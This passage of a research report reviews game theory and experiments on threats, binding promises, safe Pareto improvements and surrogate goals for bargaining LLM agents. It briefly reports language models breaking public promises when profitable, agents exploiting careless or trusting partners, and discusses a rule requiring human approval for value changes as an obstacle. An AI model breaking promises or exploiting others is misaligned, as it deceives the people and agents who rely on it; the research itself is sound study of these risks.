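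Some models cooperated anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol checked every time, and its pairs avoided both dangers in every episode. Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 90 percent of cases, and its pairs avoided both dangers in 78 percent of episodes. The corresponding figures were 51 and 22 percent for Muse Spark 1.1, and 27 and 0 percent for Fable 5. Only three of 14 open-weight models did better than agents that chose at random, which succeeded in 12 percent of episodes.

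These rates don't reliably measure trust. Muse Spark and Fable gave fewer than half of their answers in a valid format, so some of their failures were errors. Successes don't necessarily show trust either. If checking costs more than 0.15 (the usual cost is 0.10), a selfish agent shouldn't check even if it is certain that its partner will. GPT-5.6 Sol still checked in 70 percent of cases at a cost of 0.30. It seems to have weighed the team's result as well as its own, and an agent that does this needs less confidence in its partner to choose checking.

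In another test, Malenfant scripted the partner to always cooperate and varied the agent's share of the team's reward. GPT-5.6 Sol switched to checking at almost exactly the share where checking began to raise its own payoff. But Opus checked in 46 percent of the cases where checking lowered its own payoff, and Fable in 98 percent. Since the partner's behaviour was fixed, this test measures how the models respond to incentives, not to the risk that a partner won't cooperate.

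The agents can post messages only after they decide whether to check, so the game also doesn't test talking first. To find out whether talk reduces fear, an experiment would have to let some agents exchange promises before this decision and compare them with agents that can't. It would also help to vary the loss from cooperating alone, since talk should matter most near the point where cooperation would otherwise break down.

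### When talk is enough and when a promise must bind

With the payoffs after partial disarmament, talk is probably enough for A and B. A company can stay peaceful as long as it thinks the probability of a suit is below 0.6, and if it trusts its rival wrongly, it gets 4 instead of 5. Each company mainly needs to tell the other that it intends to keep the peace, and it is better if both speak than if only one does.

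Before disarmament, relying on talk is a gamble. The promise would have to bring the probability of a suit below 0.4, although a company that intended to sue would make the same promise, and misplaced trust would lower its payoff from 4 to 1. A small binding penalty would be more reliable. If each company loses P whenever it sues, both F and W fall by P, and the condition for peace becomes

2 + P > 3 - P,

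or P above 0.5. The penalty can be this small because it makes suing less tempting and also gives each company less reason to fear that the other will sue. It must apply to both companies, and each must know that it applies to the other.

If F is 11, peace fails even when both companies know the payoffs and trust each other completely. A company that believes its rival's promise does best by suing, so a more convincing promise only gives it more reason to sue. The penalty must be at least 1 to remove this incentive, and somewhat more if the companies are unsure of each other. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise (2026)* reports that frontier language models readily break public promises when it is in their interest, so it would be unwise to rely on AI agents' honesty instead of a penalty.

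In the original example, where each company gains 3 by launching and reduces the other's payoff by 1, talk fails for a different reason. Suppose neither company has bound itself to sue, but each holds back because it fears that the other will. "I won't sue if you launch" would be believable, because a company that did intend to sue would want its rival to stay afraid. But a company that doesn't intend to sue also gains 1 if its rival holds back, so it has no reason to send this message, even though it would like to receive it. A conditional promise solves this problem because each company must give up its own threat to be free of the other's.

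## If neither side will give up its threat: making failure less costly

An agent that gets a better deal by making a threat may refuse any agreement to give up the threat. It may still accept an agreement that leaves its bargaining power unchanged and changes only what happens if bargaining fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) developed this idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, where people send representatives to play a game for them. Before play begins, the people agree to limit the representatives' options and to give them goals that differ from the people's own. The aim is a safe Pareto improvement, which, like a safe disarmament, leaves nobody worse off, however the representatives would otherwise have played. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give the example of two parties on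 the verge of war over a territory. Instead of fighting, they could hold a lottery that gives each party the same chance of winning the territory as it would have had in the war.

Suppose again that A can inflict a harm of 5 on B, and B can inflict only 2 on A. If talks succeed, A gets 3.5 and B gets 0.5. If they fail, both companies launch and sue, and the payoffs are -1 for A and -4 for B. Now suppose they agree that if talks fail, both will launch, neither will sue, and B will pay 3 to a charity that neither cares about. The payoffs after a failure are then 2 and -1. A is still 3 ahead of B, and in Nash's model only this difference affects the settlement, so they still settle on 3.5 and 0.5. If talks fail with probability 0.1, the agreement raises A's expected payoff from 3.05 to 3.35 and B's from 0.05 to 0.35. A would have accepted a ban on suits only if B paid it at least 1.05, but it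 would accept this agreement without any payment.

The companies could avoid the remaining loss by agreeing now on 3.5 and 0.5, but their talks may fail over those numbers.

### A dispute over a seaway

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* applies the idea to two countries that dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim either the full seaway, including part of the other's established territory, or only the disputed part. It can back its claim with its navy or a diplomatic announcement. The first country's payoff is listed first.

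| | Full, announcement | Full, navy | Partial, announcement | Partial, navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, announcement | 2, 2 | -1, 8 | -10, 10 | -10, 10 |
| Full, navy | 8, -1 | -100, -100 | -10, 10 | -10, 10 |
| Partial, announcement | 10, -10 | 10, -10 | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| Partial, navy | 10, -10 | 10, -10 | 5, 0 | -10, -10 |

If only one country claims the full seaway, it provokes international outrage, which helps its rival. Announcing a partial claim is better than either kind of full claim whatever the other country does, so only the four bottom-right cells matter. Each country would like to send its navy while the other only makes an announcement. If both expect to get 5 this way, no outcome can satisfy both, because their payoffs add up to at most 7.

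The two countries can still get a better outcome than the original dispute would give them by playing a token game. Each country secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and both reveal their papers at the same time. They have committed in advance to a lottery over real actions for each possible pair of words, so the words affect the outcome only by determining which lottery is used.

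| Words on the papers | Payoffs in the original dispute | Payoffs in the token game | What the countries then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | Share the disputed part with probability 0.2; otherwise a fair coin decides who gets the full seaway |
| First "navy", second "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | The first gets the full seaway with probability 2/3, the second with probability 1/3 |
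| Both "navy" | -10, -10 | -4, -4 | Share the disputed part or fight over it, with equal probability |

Each payoff in the token game is

0.6 × the original payoff + 2.

(The paper prints -5.5 for the last row, which corresponds to fighting with probability 5/8. That doesn't fit its own formula, which gives -4.)

Because the formula applies to every outcome, it leaves the incentives unchanged. In the original dispute, a country should send its navy if it thinks the other will do so with probability below 3/13, or about 23 percent. The threshold for writing "navy" in the token game is the same. If the countries had reduced only the loss from a naval clash, from 10 to 4, the threshold would have risen to 3/7, or 43 percent, and both would have had more reason to take the risk. With -5.5 in the last row, the threshold would have fallen to 19 percent. The token game offsets the milder war by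 also making restraint more rewarding. This is possible because control of the whole seaway is worth more in total than control of the disputed part.

If both countries use "navy" with probability 3/13, each expects 1.54 in the original dispute and 2.92 in the token game. A court or the countries' reputations could enforce the result, since anyone can check whether they followed a public lottery. The drawback is that they must sometimes fight because of a lottery result when both would rather not. If they expected to call off the fight, writing "navy" would become safer.

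### Replacing wreckage with payments

The loss that keeps the countries cautious could come from something other than a war. In their later work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players commit to destroying money. The countries could then respond to two "navy" papers by sharing the disputed part and destroying 6 each, which also leaves them with -4. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that some games have a safe improvement only if players can commit to destroying money.

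Burning money is wasteful, so they also consider selling the loss to an outsider. In their version of chicken, two drivers get -9 each if they crash and 3 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Their payoffs total -18 if they crash and 6 otherwise. The drivers agree never to crash in reality and play a token version instead. If neither swerves in the token version, together they pay 24 to whoever holds a security, which leaves them as badly off as a crash would have.

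In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each refuses to swerve with probability 1/6. The security then pays out with probability 1/36, so it is worth 24/36 = 2/3. If the drivers sell it at that price and split the proceeds, each driver's expected payoff rises from 2.67 to 3, the most they could average without crashing.

The buyer profits from a breakdown, so it must have no influence on the drivers. The drivers must not try to raise the price by committing to reckless play before the sale. They must not learn the price until they have played, since each could infer from it something about how the other is likely to play. It would be hard to keep such a buyer out of a dispute between warring states.

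### Giving an agent something harmless to protect

A threat does less damage if it is aimed at something the threatened party doesn't mind losing. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives to their agent so that others will threaten it instead of what the person cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term in a blog post in 2017.

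*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a businessman, Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob therefore makes his agent treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is as likely to give in as before. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

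In the original example, a suit by A costs A 1 and B 5. Suppose B's agent responds to a threat by A to burn 1 as if this would cost B 5. Both threats are then equally effective and cost A the same to carry out, so A has no reason to prefer the harmless one. B can give A a reason by having the agent respond the same way to a threat to burn only 0.9, which saves A 0.1 whenever the threat fails. B could instead make its agent less willing to give in to threats to sue. But if A didn't understand the arrangement and threatened to sue anyway, the agent would resist this real threat more often than B wanted.

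B can adopt a surrogate goal without working out what A's threat is worth, which B would have to do to buy A off. The surrogate goal also leaves A no worse off, whereas a commitment by B never to give in would take away A's advantage.

### Tests in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models such a goal. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for an entry in its directory. In the ordinary version of the threat, the company will spread damaging rumours if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it will burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost. The scenarios also have a pointless version, in which the threatener might spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

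They compared three main methods:

- **A simple prompt** explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Three separate steps** have a model detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. Each step starts afresh, so the model that decides never sees that the real threat was harmless.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on examples, so that it answers surrogate threats as it or another model had answered ordinary ones.

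They sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat. They measured the average squared difference between these rates. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method was nearly as good, and the simple prompt did much worse. The order was the same across the models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. But GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method gave results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

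A surrogate goal should not matter outside threats. An agent that took it literally might campaign against an art installation in which somebody burns banknotes. The researchers therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn although nobody was making a threat, and measured how far each method changed the models' choices:

| Method | Approximate change in the probability of preventing the burning |
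|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of these tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but it did not have this effect on GPT-4. The three-step method therefore looks like the best compromise. It leaves the model unchanged when no surrogate threat is detected, so most of its side effects must come from errors in detection.

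The default behaviour that the methods had to reproduce was partly artificial, because the researchers had to write instructions that made the models give in to some threats and ignore pointless ones. In preliminary tests, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The models are also old, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024.

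The scenarios allowed only two responses, giving in or not, and each surrogate threat had an obvious counterpart. If Bob's agent could also answer the advertisements with a campaign of its own, the matching response to burnt money would be unclear. No threatener took part, so the results show that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a threatener would choose the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

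### Agreeing on which improvement to use

A game can have many safe improvements, and each side may insist on the one it likes best. Allowing payments between the players creates more safe improvements, but in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games it also tended to make choosing one harder, because every payment that favours one player costs the other.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for programs that can read each other. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their clients. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first client and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants can't agree on a slot, both clients get 0. Each assistant may demand its client's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield.

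The remedy is to add a second stage to each program. If both programs have this stage and their demands clash, each announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the result of the clash stands. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, an agent never loses by including outcomes that give the other agent no more than the other would have got by yielding completely. If both include these outcomes, each gets at least its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. Here that payoff is 1, so the clients meet in slot 3 or do better.

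*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* applies this to two countries disputing a territory worth 100, where war gives each a payoff of -50. A country that concedes the whole territory gets 0, so the second stage guarantees each country at least 0 instead of -50. The second stage also rules out annihilation if both states would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. But it can't guarantee either side more than it would get by conceding everything, because each may again insist on its favourite outcome when they choose the fallback.

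### When a cheaper failure invites bolder demands

People may take more risks once they are insured. The race between A and B to commit shows how much damage this can do. If both commit at once, each gets -4, whereas a company that waits while the other commits gets -1, its worst payoff in any efficient outcome. Suppose they therefore agree that a clash will cost each of them only 1:

| | B commits at once | B waits |
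|---|---|---|
| A commits at once | -1, -1 | 3, -1 |
| A waits | -1, 3 | 2, 2 |

If both companies had kept committing at once with probability 1/4, as in the earlier equilibrium, their expected payoffs would have risen from 1.25 to 1.44. But a company now does as well by committing as by waiting if the other commits, and does better by 1 if the other waits. If both respond by always committing, each gets -1, much worse than with no agreement. The companies can rely on the improvement only if their demands stay the same. In the charity example, a failure lowers each company's payoff by 1.5 instead of 4.5, so the agreement leaves them worse off if talks fail more than three times as often.

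In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk replies that an agent should take part only if the other side's demands don't rise as a result. It proposes two versions of this condition:

- **Participation independence:** an agent demands the same as it would have if the other had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent demands the same as it would have if it had known, before setting its demands, that the other would not take part.

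An agent that demands 60 percent of a resource whether or not the other agent takes part meets the first condition. It violates the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known in advance that the other agent wouldn't take part. The Center hasn't decided which condition is necessary. It also thinks DiGiovanni and colleagues' procedure needs revising, because it offers the fallback even to agents that bargain more aggressively.

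For surrogate goals, the order of decisions matters. If B's agent gets the goal before deciding what to demand, the agent still has something to lose if negotiation fails. If B sets the demands itself, knowing that only its agent will mind the burnt money, B has little reason to moderate them.

### Making the other side believe it

A will threaten to burn money only if it believes that B's agent cares whether money is burned. Suppose an ordinary threat fails with probability 0.2. With e = 1 and c = 1, it is worth 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6 to A. If A also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the surrogate goal is fake, a threat to burn money succeeds with probability 0.72. A then prefers this threat only if carrying it out means burning less than 0.43, which is less than half of c. The Center suggests making surrogate threats cheaper to carry out for this reason.

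The right discount also depends on what a suit would cost A. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) considers threateners who know more than their targets about these costs, which may include damage to their reputation or reactions from third parties. If B sets the substitute's cost to A at 1 but a suit costs A only 0.5, A will still threaten to sue. If a suit costs A 2, A will threaten to burn money instead, but threatening becomes more attractive than before. A would have threatened to sue only if the probability of failure was below 1/3, but it will threaten to burn money at any probability below 1/2. A target that doesn't know the threatener's costs will therefore find it hard to attract threats to the substitute without also encouraging them.

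Token games are easier to verify than surrogate goals, because the players only have to show afterwards that they did what the result required. Verifying a surrogate goal requires insight into how an agent makes decisions, which seems infeasible if the agent is a person. For AI agents, the Center wants to find out whether it is enough to show that a developer gave its agent the goal and left all the bargaining to the agent. If so, the other side might not need to know how the agent would have behaved in every other situation.

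### A reason for each side to take part

Each side has to decide for itself whether to take part, even if both would gain. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that adding the second stage doesn't make an agent worse off. If the other program lacks it, both act as they would have anyway, and if both have it, the result is at least as good as the clash it replaces. The argument assumes that nobody punishes an agent for being willing to renegotiate. The Center defends a version of this assumption by arguing that if A offers a fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder because of it, an agent that bargained harder would lose the fallback. But another agent might judge A crudely, for example by whether A uses such arrangements at all, and raise its demands against everyone who does.

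The proofs also assume that the agents commit independently of each other. Agents that commit first can influence those that follow, which may change the incentives. In unpublished work, the Center found that the core argument seems to hold without this assumption, but it hasn't yet checked the details.

According to the Center, Oesterheld also objects that an arrangement may improve on how an agent would have bargained by default and still be worse for it than some other strategy. Suppose only A can do harm, and B holds back under threat and gets -1. A surrogate goal protects B when threats fail, but B still gets -1 when they work. If B could visibly commit to launching before A committed to a threat, A would gain nothing by threatening, and B would get 2. But if A had already committed, B would be sued and get -3. B might reasonably prefer the surrogate goal if it doesn't know which side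 will commit first.

Developers could also rule out the method by accident. The Center gives the example of a prudent-sounding rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval. This would stop a system from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis where it couldn't reach anyone for approval.

### What giving up the threat would achieve instead

If threats always work, nobody sues, so redirecting the threats to a harmless substitute gains nothing, whereas giving them up gains each company 2 in the original example. The substitute helps only when somebody carries out a threat. Suppose each threat is carried out by mistake with probability 0.1. The table shows how each agreement changes the payoffs of A and B, assuming that the substitute deters as well as a suit and costs the threatener the same.

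| Case | Both give up their threats | Both redirect them to a harmless substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Both can harm, e = 1 | +2.6, +2.6 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| Both can harm, e = 4 | -0.4, -0.4 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| Only A can harm, e = 1 | -0.9, +3.5 | 0, +0.5 |

In the first case, giving up the threats is far better than the substitute, because it also frees the companies to launch. In the second, the substitute preserves the threats' protection and removes most of the damage from mistakes. In the third, A would refuse to give up its threat without compensation but loses nothing by accepting the substitute. The substitute still doesn't free B to launch.

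A substitute is less attractive to a spiteful opponent, because it spares B the damage that the opponent wants. If A values each unit of B's loss at 0.1 of a unit of its own gain, carrying out a suit costs A only 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 in utility, so the substitute must cost less than 0.5 to attract its threats. If A values each unit at more than 0.2, it would rather sue than use even a free substitute. The seaway agreement has a similar weakness. A country that expects to send its navy against a mere announcement gets 5 with or without the token game, but the token game raises its rival's payoff from 0 to 2, so even slight spite would make that country refuse. If it expected a naval clash instead, both countries would gain 6 by agreeing, and it would sign unless it valued its rival's loss at least as much as its own gain.

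## Testing such agreements between AI agents

The calculations predict what A and B will do if they understand the game and pursue its payoffs. AI agents may not reliably do either, so a company that wants its agents to negotiate such agreements should test them first. It can have many pairs of agents play the launch-and-sue game with and without an agreement and compare the results.

### A test with four conditions

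Each agent first decides whether to bind itself to suing if the other launches. Both then decide whether to launch, and finally whether to sue. The first decision has to be part of the test, because a selfish agent that couldn't bind itself would have no credible threat to give up. The pairs play under four conditions, each of which adds one element to the condition before it:

1. **No talk.** The agents have no contact before they play.
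2. **Talk.** They exchange non-binding messages before the first decision.
3. **Talk and a ban.** After the messages, each can sign a ban on suits and on threats to sue. If both sign, the software removes these options. If only one signs, nothing changes.
4. **Talk, a ban and payments.** An agent can also offer the other a payment for signing, which the software transfers if both sign.

The experimenter should record how many suits the agents file, how many agents launch, what each agent earns, and how often agents refuse to sign an agreement or break one they have signed. No single measure is enough. In the original example, the threats work, so nobody sues even without a ban, and the ban's benefit appears only in the launches and the payoffs. If e = 4, a ban also leads to more launches, but it lowers the payoffs.

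Four versions of the game cover the main cases:

| Game | Joint payoff without an agreement | Joint payoff with a ban | Who should refuse an unpaid ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can harm, e = 1 | 0 | 4 | Nobody |
| Both can harm, e = 4 | 0 | -2 | Both |
| Only A can harm, e = 1 | 2 | 4 | A |
| A can inflict 5 and B only 2, e = 1, both spiteful (s = 0.6) | -5 | 4 | A |

An agent that signs every agreement would look cooperative in the first game. The second game would show that it signs indiscriminately, as would the third and fourth if the agent plays A. In the third game, A should sign only if B offers more than 1, and in the fourth, only if B offers more than 0.375.

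To create spiteful agents, the experimenter can instruct them to maximise their own payoff minus 0.6 times the other's. The experimenter should check that the instruction works. An agent that follows it should give up 0.5 units of its own payoff to destroy one unit of the other's when it has nothing else to gain, but should not give up 0.8. Tests with these agents show how an agreement performs against spite, but don't measure how often models are spiteful without such an instruction.

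Pairs that sign the agreement are harder to compare with pairs that don't, because the two groups may differ in other ways. The early experiments that let people choose whether to threaten had the same problem. The experimenter can avoid it by imposing the ban on a random half of the pairs, which also shows what the agents that refuse would have earned under the ban.

If the software blocks agents from suing, they can't break a promise not to sue, so the test needs a version in which they can still sue but face a penalty if caught. If the software detects half of all breaches, the threshold penalty for a spiteful agent with s = 0.6 is 4, so the agent should break the promise at a penalty of 2 and keep it at a penalty of 6.

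An experiment needs roughly 90 pairs per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in signing from 50 to 70 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Many existing experiments are much smaller.

### Talk with nothing to sign

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) compared the first two conditions in a simpler game. In each period, two agents choose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, an agent's possible results are attacking while the other does nothing, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The prompt gives this ranking without numbers. Each of four models played 20 games per condition.

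Without messages, 65 percent of games ended in an attack. With a public channel for non-binding messages, 42.5 percent did. The rate fell from 90 to 50 percent for Google's Gemini and from 75 to 30 percent for GPT-5 Mini, but only from 95 to 90 percent for GPT-5. Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in either condition.

The content of the messages can explain very little of this. Agents saw each other's messages only from the next period on, and 51 of the 52 wars without messages and 33 of the 34 wars with them began in the first period, before any agent had read a message. The prospect of talking may have made the agents more patient, or the extra text in the prompt may have changed how they saw the game. Testing the effect of talk therefore requires a round of messages before the first action.

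Messages also failed to protect agents that stayed peaceful, which an evaluator would miss by counting only the games in which both agents attacked. Those games fell from 27 without messages to 7 with them, but games in which one agent attacked a peaceful one went from 25 to 27.

When Chupilkin told the agents that the game would last exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in an attack, 60 of them in the first period. The games in the other conditions also stopped after ten periods, but the agents didn't know they would. This fits the earlier warning about agreements in which everybody knows the last step. When three agents played without knowing when the game would end, 81.3 percent of games ended in an attack.

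This experiment is closer to the surprise suits than to the original example, because the attack isn't a threat in the sense used for A and B. An agent can attack only while everyone has been peaceful, so it can't use the attack to punish anything. The agents also have no other activity that they might give up for fear of an attack.

### Promises that agents can break

Researchers studied agreements between artificial agents in the board game Diplomacy before language models could play it well. In the game, seven players command the powers of early 20th-century Europe and compete for territories called supply centres. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, let agents agree on contracts about their joint plans. These agents did better than agents that couldn't make agreements.

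However, agents that broke their contracts could take advantage of those that kept them. Kramár and colleagues then gave agents an inclination to punish contract breakers, which sharply reduced the advantage of breaking a contract. Here the willingness to do harm made the agreements hold, so banning all retaliation might have left them worthless.

Standard Diplomacy can't show whether an agreement leaves everyone better off, because only one player wins and two players who cooperate gain at the expense of the others. *Welfare Diplomacy* removes this limitation by giving each player one point a year for every supply centre it controls, minus one for every military unit it has, even if the unit never moves.

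Agents based on language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 played this version in games of ten in-game years, with three rounds of messages before each turn. Most reached high welfare by disarming together, and they took fewer supply centres from each other than in the standard game. But they were highly exploitable when the researchers added agents designed to take advantage of them. Each group played only five games, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

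Tests that use a scripted promise-breaker should have it break the agreement late in the game as well as early. On a simplified board with at least six players, the researchers prove that everyone can disarm together in equilibrium in any year except two years before the end. A player that rearms in that year still has time to seize undefended centres, but the others don't have enough time to retaliate.

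### Promises that the software enforces

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. The software carries out the proposals if all the agents commit; otherwise, each is free to act as it likes. This is a conditional promise, but the agents learn what to promise instead of following a prewritten rule.

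In a prisoner's dilemma where each agent gets -1 if both cooperate and -2 if both defect, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. When they had no joint commitment, they defected. Agents that learned independently, without any way to commit, also learned to defect. Zhu and colleagues repeated the training ten times for each method.

The agents also learned not to cooperate with a partner that proposed to defect, so an agent that always made this proposal gained nothing from them. But they accepted plans in which only the partner cooperated, so they would exploit a careless partner. One version of the training penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off. This penalty helps agents find good agreements, but a company that wants its agent to bargain hard may not use it.

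In another of their games, agents can compensate each other without money. If one agent gives way and the other doesn't, the first gets -1 and the second gets 2. If they act alike, both get 0. No agreement about a single round can benefit both agents. When they could commit to several rounds, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round. An agent that loses by giving up its threat might similarly accept a later concession instead of a payment.

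Language models have made enforced promises in simulated financial crises. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 depositors over 12 rounds. The bank can pay everyone if they leave their money in, but early withdrawals force it to sell assets at a loss. A depositor that fears the others will withdraw should therefore withdraw first, much as a company that fears a surprise lawsuit should sue first. In the condition without agreements, depositors could not communicate.

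Fu and colleagues compared this with three kinds of promise not to withdraw. In the first, the bank asks for unpaid promises; in the second, depositors form a coalition; and in the third, the bank pays for promises. They built similar versions for lenders deciding whether to renew a loan and for backers deciding whether to fund a project. Each cell of the table shows how often the bank, borrower or project failed in 35 runs, five for each of seven models.

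| | No agreement | Unpaid promises | Coalition | Paid promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 29% | 26% | 46% |
| Loan renewal | 83% | 37% | 43% | 49% |
| Project funding | 23% | 14% | 14% | 3% |

The promises helped in all three settings, but not with every model. GPT-terra's bank failed in all five runs with a coalition, while the banks of five other models survived all five. Five runs are weak evidence about a single model, since a bank with a 20 percent chance of surviving each run would fail all five about a third of the time.

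When agents committed more than 45 percent of the funds within three rounds, 82 percent of runs succeeded, compared with 37 percent when they committed at most 10 percent. Fu and colleagues conclude that early promises lead other agents to stay. This is plausible, but models that are already more trusting would also promise earlier and withdraw less. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could make a random share of the depositors commit in the first round and see whether the rest stay.

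The study has no condition in which agents can talk but not commit, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the binding promises and how much from the information agents exchange about them.

### What payments add

Paid promises had the highest failure rate of the three kinds in the first two settings and the lowest in the third, project funding. Fu and colleagues also measured welfare, which includes costs such as money sitting idle while a project waits for backers, and paid promises did worst on this measure in every setting. Their advantage in project funding came mostly from one model, Sonnet. Its projects never launched without payment and always launched with it, but its welfare was slightly lower with payment.

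This is weak evidence against payments for giving up a threat. The bank paid only if it survived, but each payment it promised counted as a debt in the meantime, so it made few offers and fewer depositors committed. Paid promises were also impossible to cancel, while depositors could leave the other arrangements after giving notice. Above all, the depositors all gained if the bank survived, so none of them needed compensation. If only A can do harm, A does need compensation, because it would otherwise lose by signing.

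In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents agree on binding transfers of reward. When Zhu and colleagues ran this method on their prisoner's dilemma, the agents failed to find a contract that both would accept, and defected. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of hand-written rules about which contracts to consider. They were comparing the method with their own, so the result is better evidence of how hard it is to find a good contract than of what a good contract can do.

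Language models seem to be better at this. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in every possible combination. In one condition, each agent proposed a contract that specified payments for particular actions, and the agents then voted on the proposals and played under the winning one. In another, they proposed and voted on a mediator, which acts for everyone who delegates to it and can base its choice on who has delegated. The mediator is similar to a conditional promise without payments.

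On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the agents averaged 0.07 without any such arrangement, 0.70 with a mediator, and 0.80 with contracts. Both arrangements raised cooperation even though the agents had instructions to maximise only their own points.

The gains from contracts were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Claude's figure varied a lot between games, but Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude was sometimes too generous. With a mediator, both models averaged about 0.86. An agreement with payments can therefore raise the total payoff and still be a poor deal for whoever has the weaker negotiator, so the test should record each agent's payoff separately.

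Payments can also replace threats. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate the minimum share of their rewards that agents must pass to each other to make cooperating best for each agent, whatever the others do. Suppose A and B have e = 4, drop their threats, and each pass a share g of their payoff to the other, including losses. An agent that launches while the other holds back gets 3 × (1 - g) - 4g = 3 - 7g, compared with 0 for holding back. Holding back is better if g is above 3/7, or about 43 percent, and the threshold is the same if the other agent launches. Both agents then hold back and get 0, as they did under the threats, but without the risk that a threat is carried out by mistake. The fourth condition of the test could offer this arrangement in the second game, where a ban alone would leave both worse off.

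### When the prompt only describes an agreement

Telling a model that an agreement exists is easier than building one. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the easier approach on a large scale in *GT-HarmBench*. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the structure of a simple two-player game. In one, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Fifteen models, each playing against a copy of itself, reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 percent of scenarios.

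Cobben and colleagues then added a description of one of five mechanisms to the prompts of six models: messages between the players, a binding contract, a contract with penalties, payments, or a mediator that recommends an action to each player. On average, all five raised the share of best outcomes. The mediator raised it the most, by 31 percentage points, and the binding contract the least, by 3. Part of the mediator's effect may be that models tend to follow recommendations.

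In the scenarios based on chicken, messages and contracts made crashes more common. Both players went straight and crashed in 6 percent of cases with neither, 26 percent with messages, and 38 percent with contracts. The prompts told the models that the other party would swerve, so they often went straight. A contract that actually bound both players to swerve would have made a crash impossible.

The result fits Baliga and Sjöström's point that reassurance backfires when fear of a clash restrains each side. It also shows what could go wrong in practice if A's agent reads B's promise to give way but is not itself restricted. In a test of a ban, the software should therefore remove the banned actions, and both agents should see the whole agreement, including their own obligations.

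### Which parts of the test are still empty

All of these recent studies include a condition without an agreement, but they differ in what they compare it with:

| Study | Talk only | Binding promise | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin | Yes | No | No |
| Fu and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, for a binding promise |
| Tewolde and colleagues | No | Yes, through a mediator | Yes, but without a ban |
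| Zhu and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, but without a ban |
| Cobben and colleagues | Described in the prompt | Described in the prompt | Described in the prompt |

None of these studies lets agents agree to ban a harmful action that one agent uses to stop another from doing what it prefers. The agents usually give up defection or withdrawal, which benefits or protects the agent that does it. A suit is different because it costs A something and serves only to restrict B. The studies therefore can't show whether a ban would free agents to act on their preferences. The tests of surrogate goals did present models with threats, but didn't offer them an agreement to sign.

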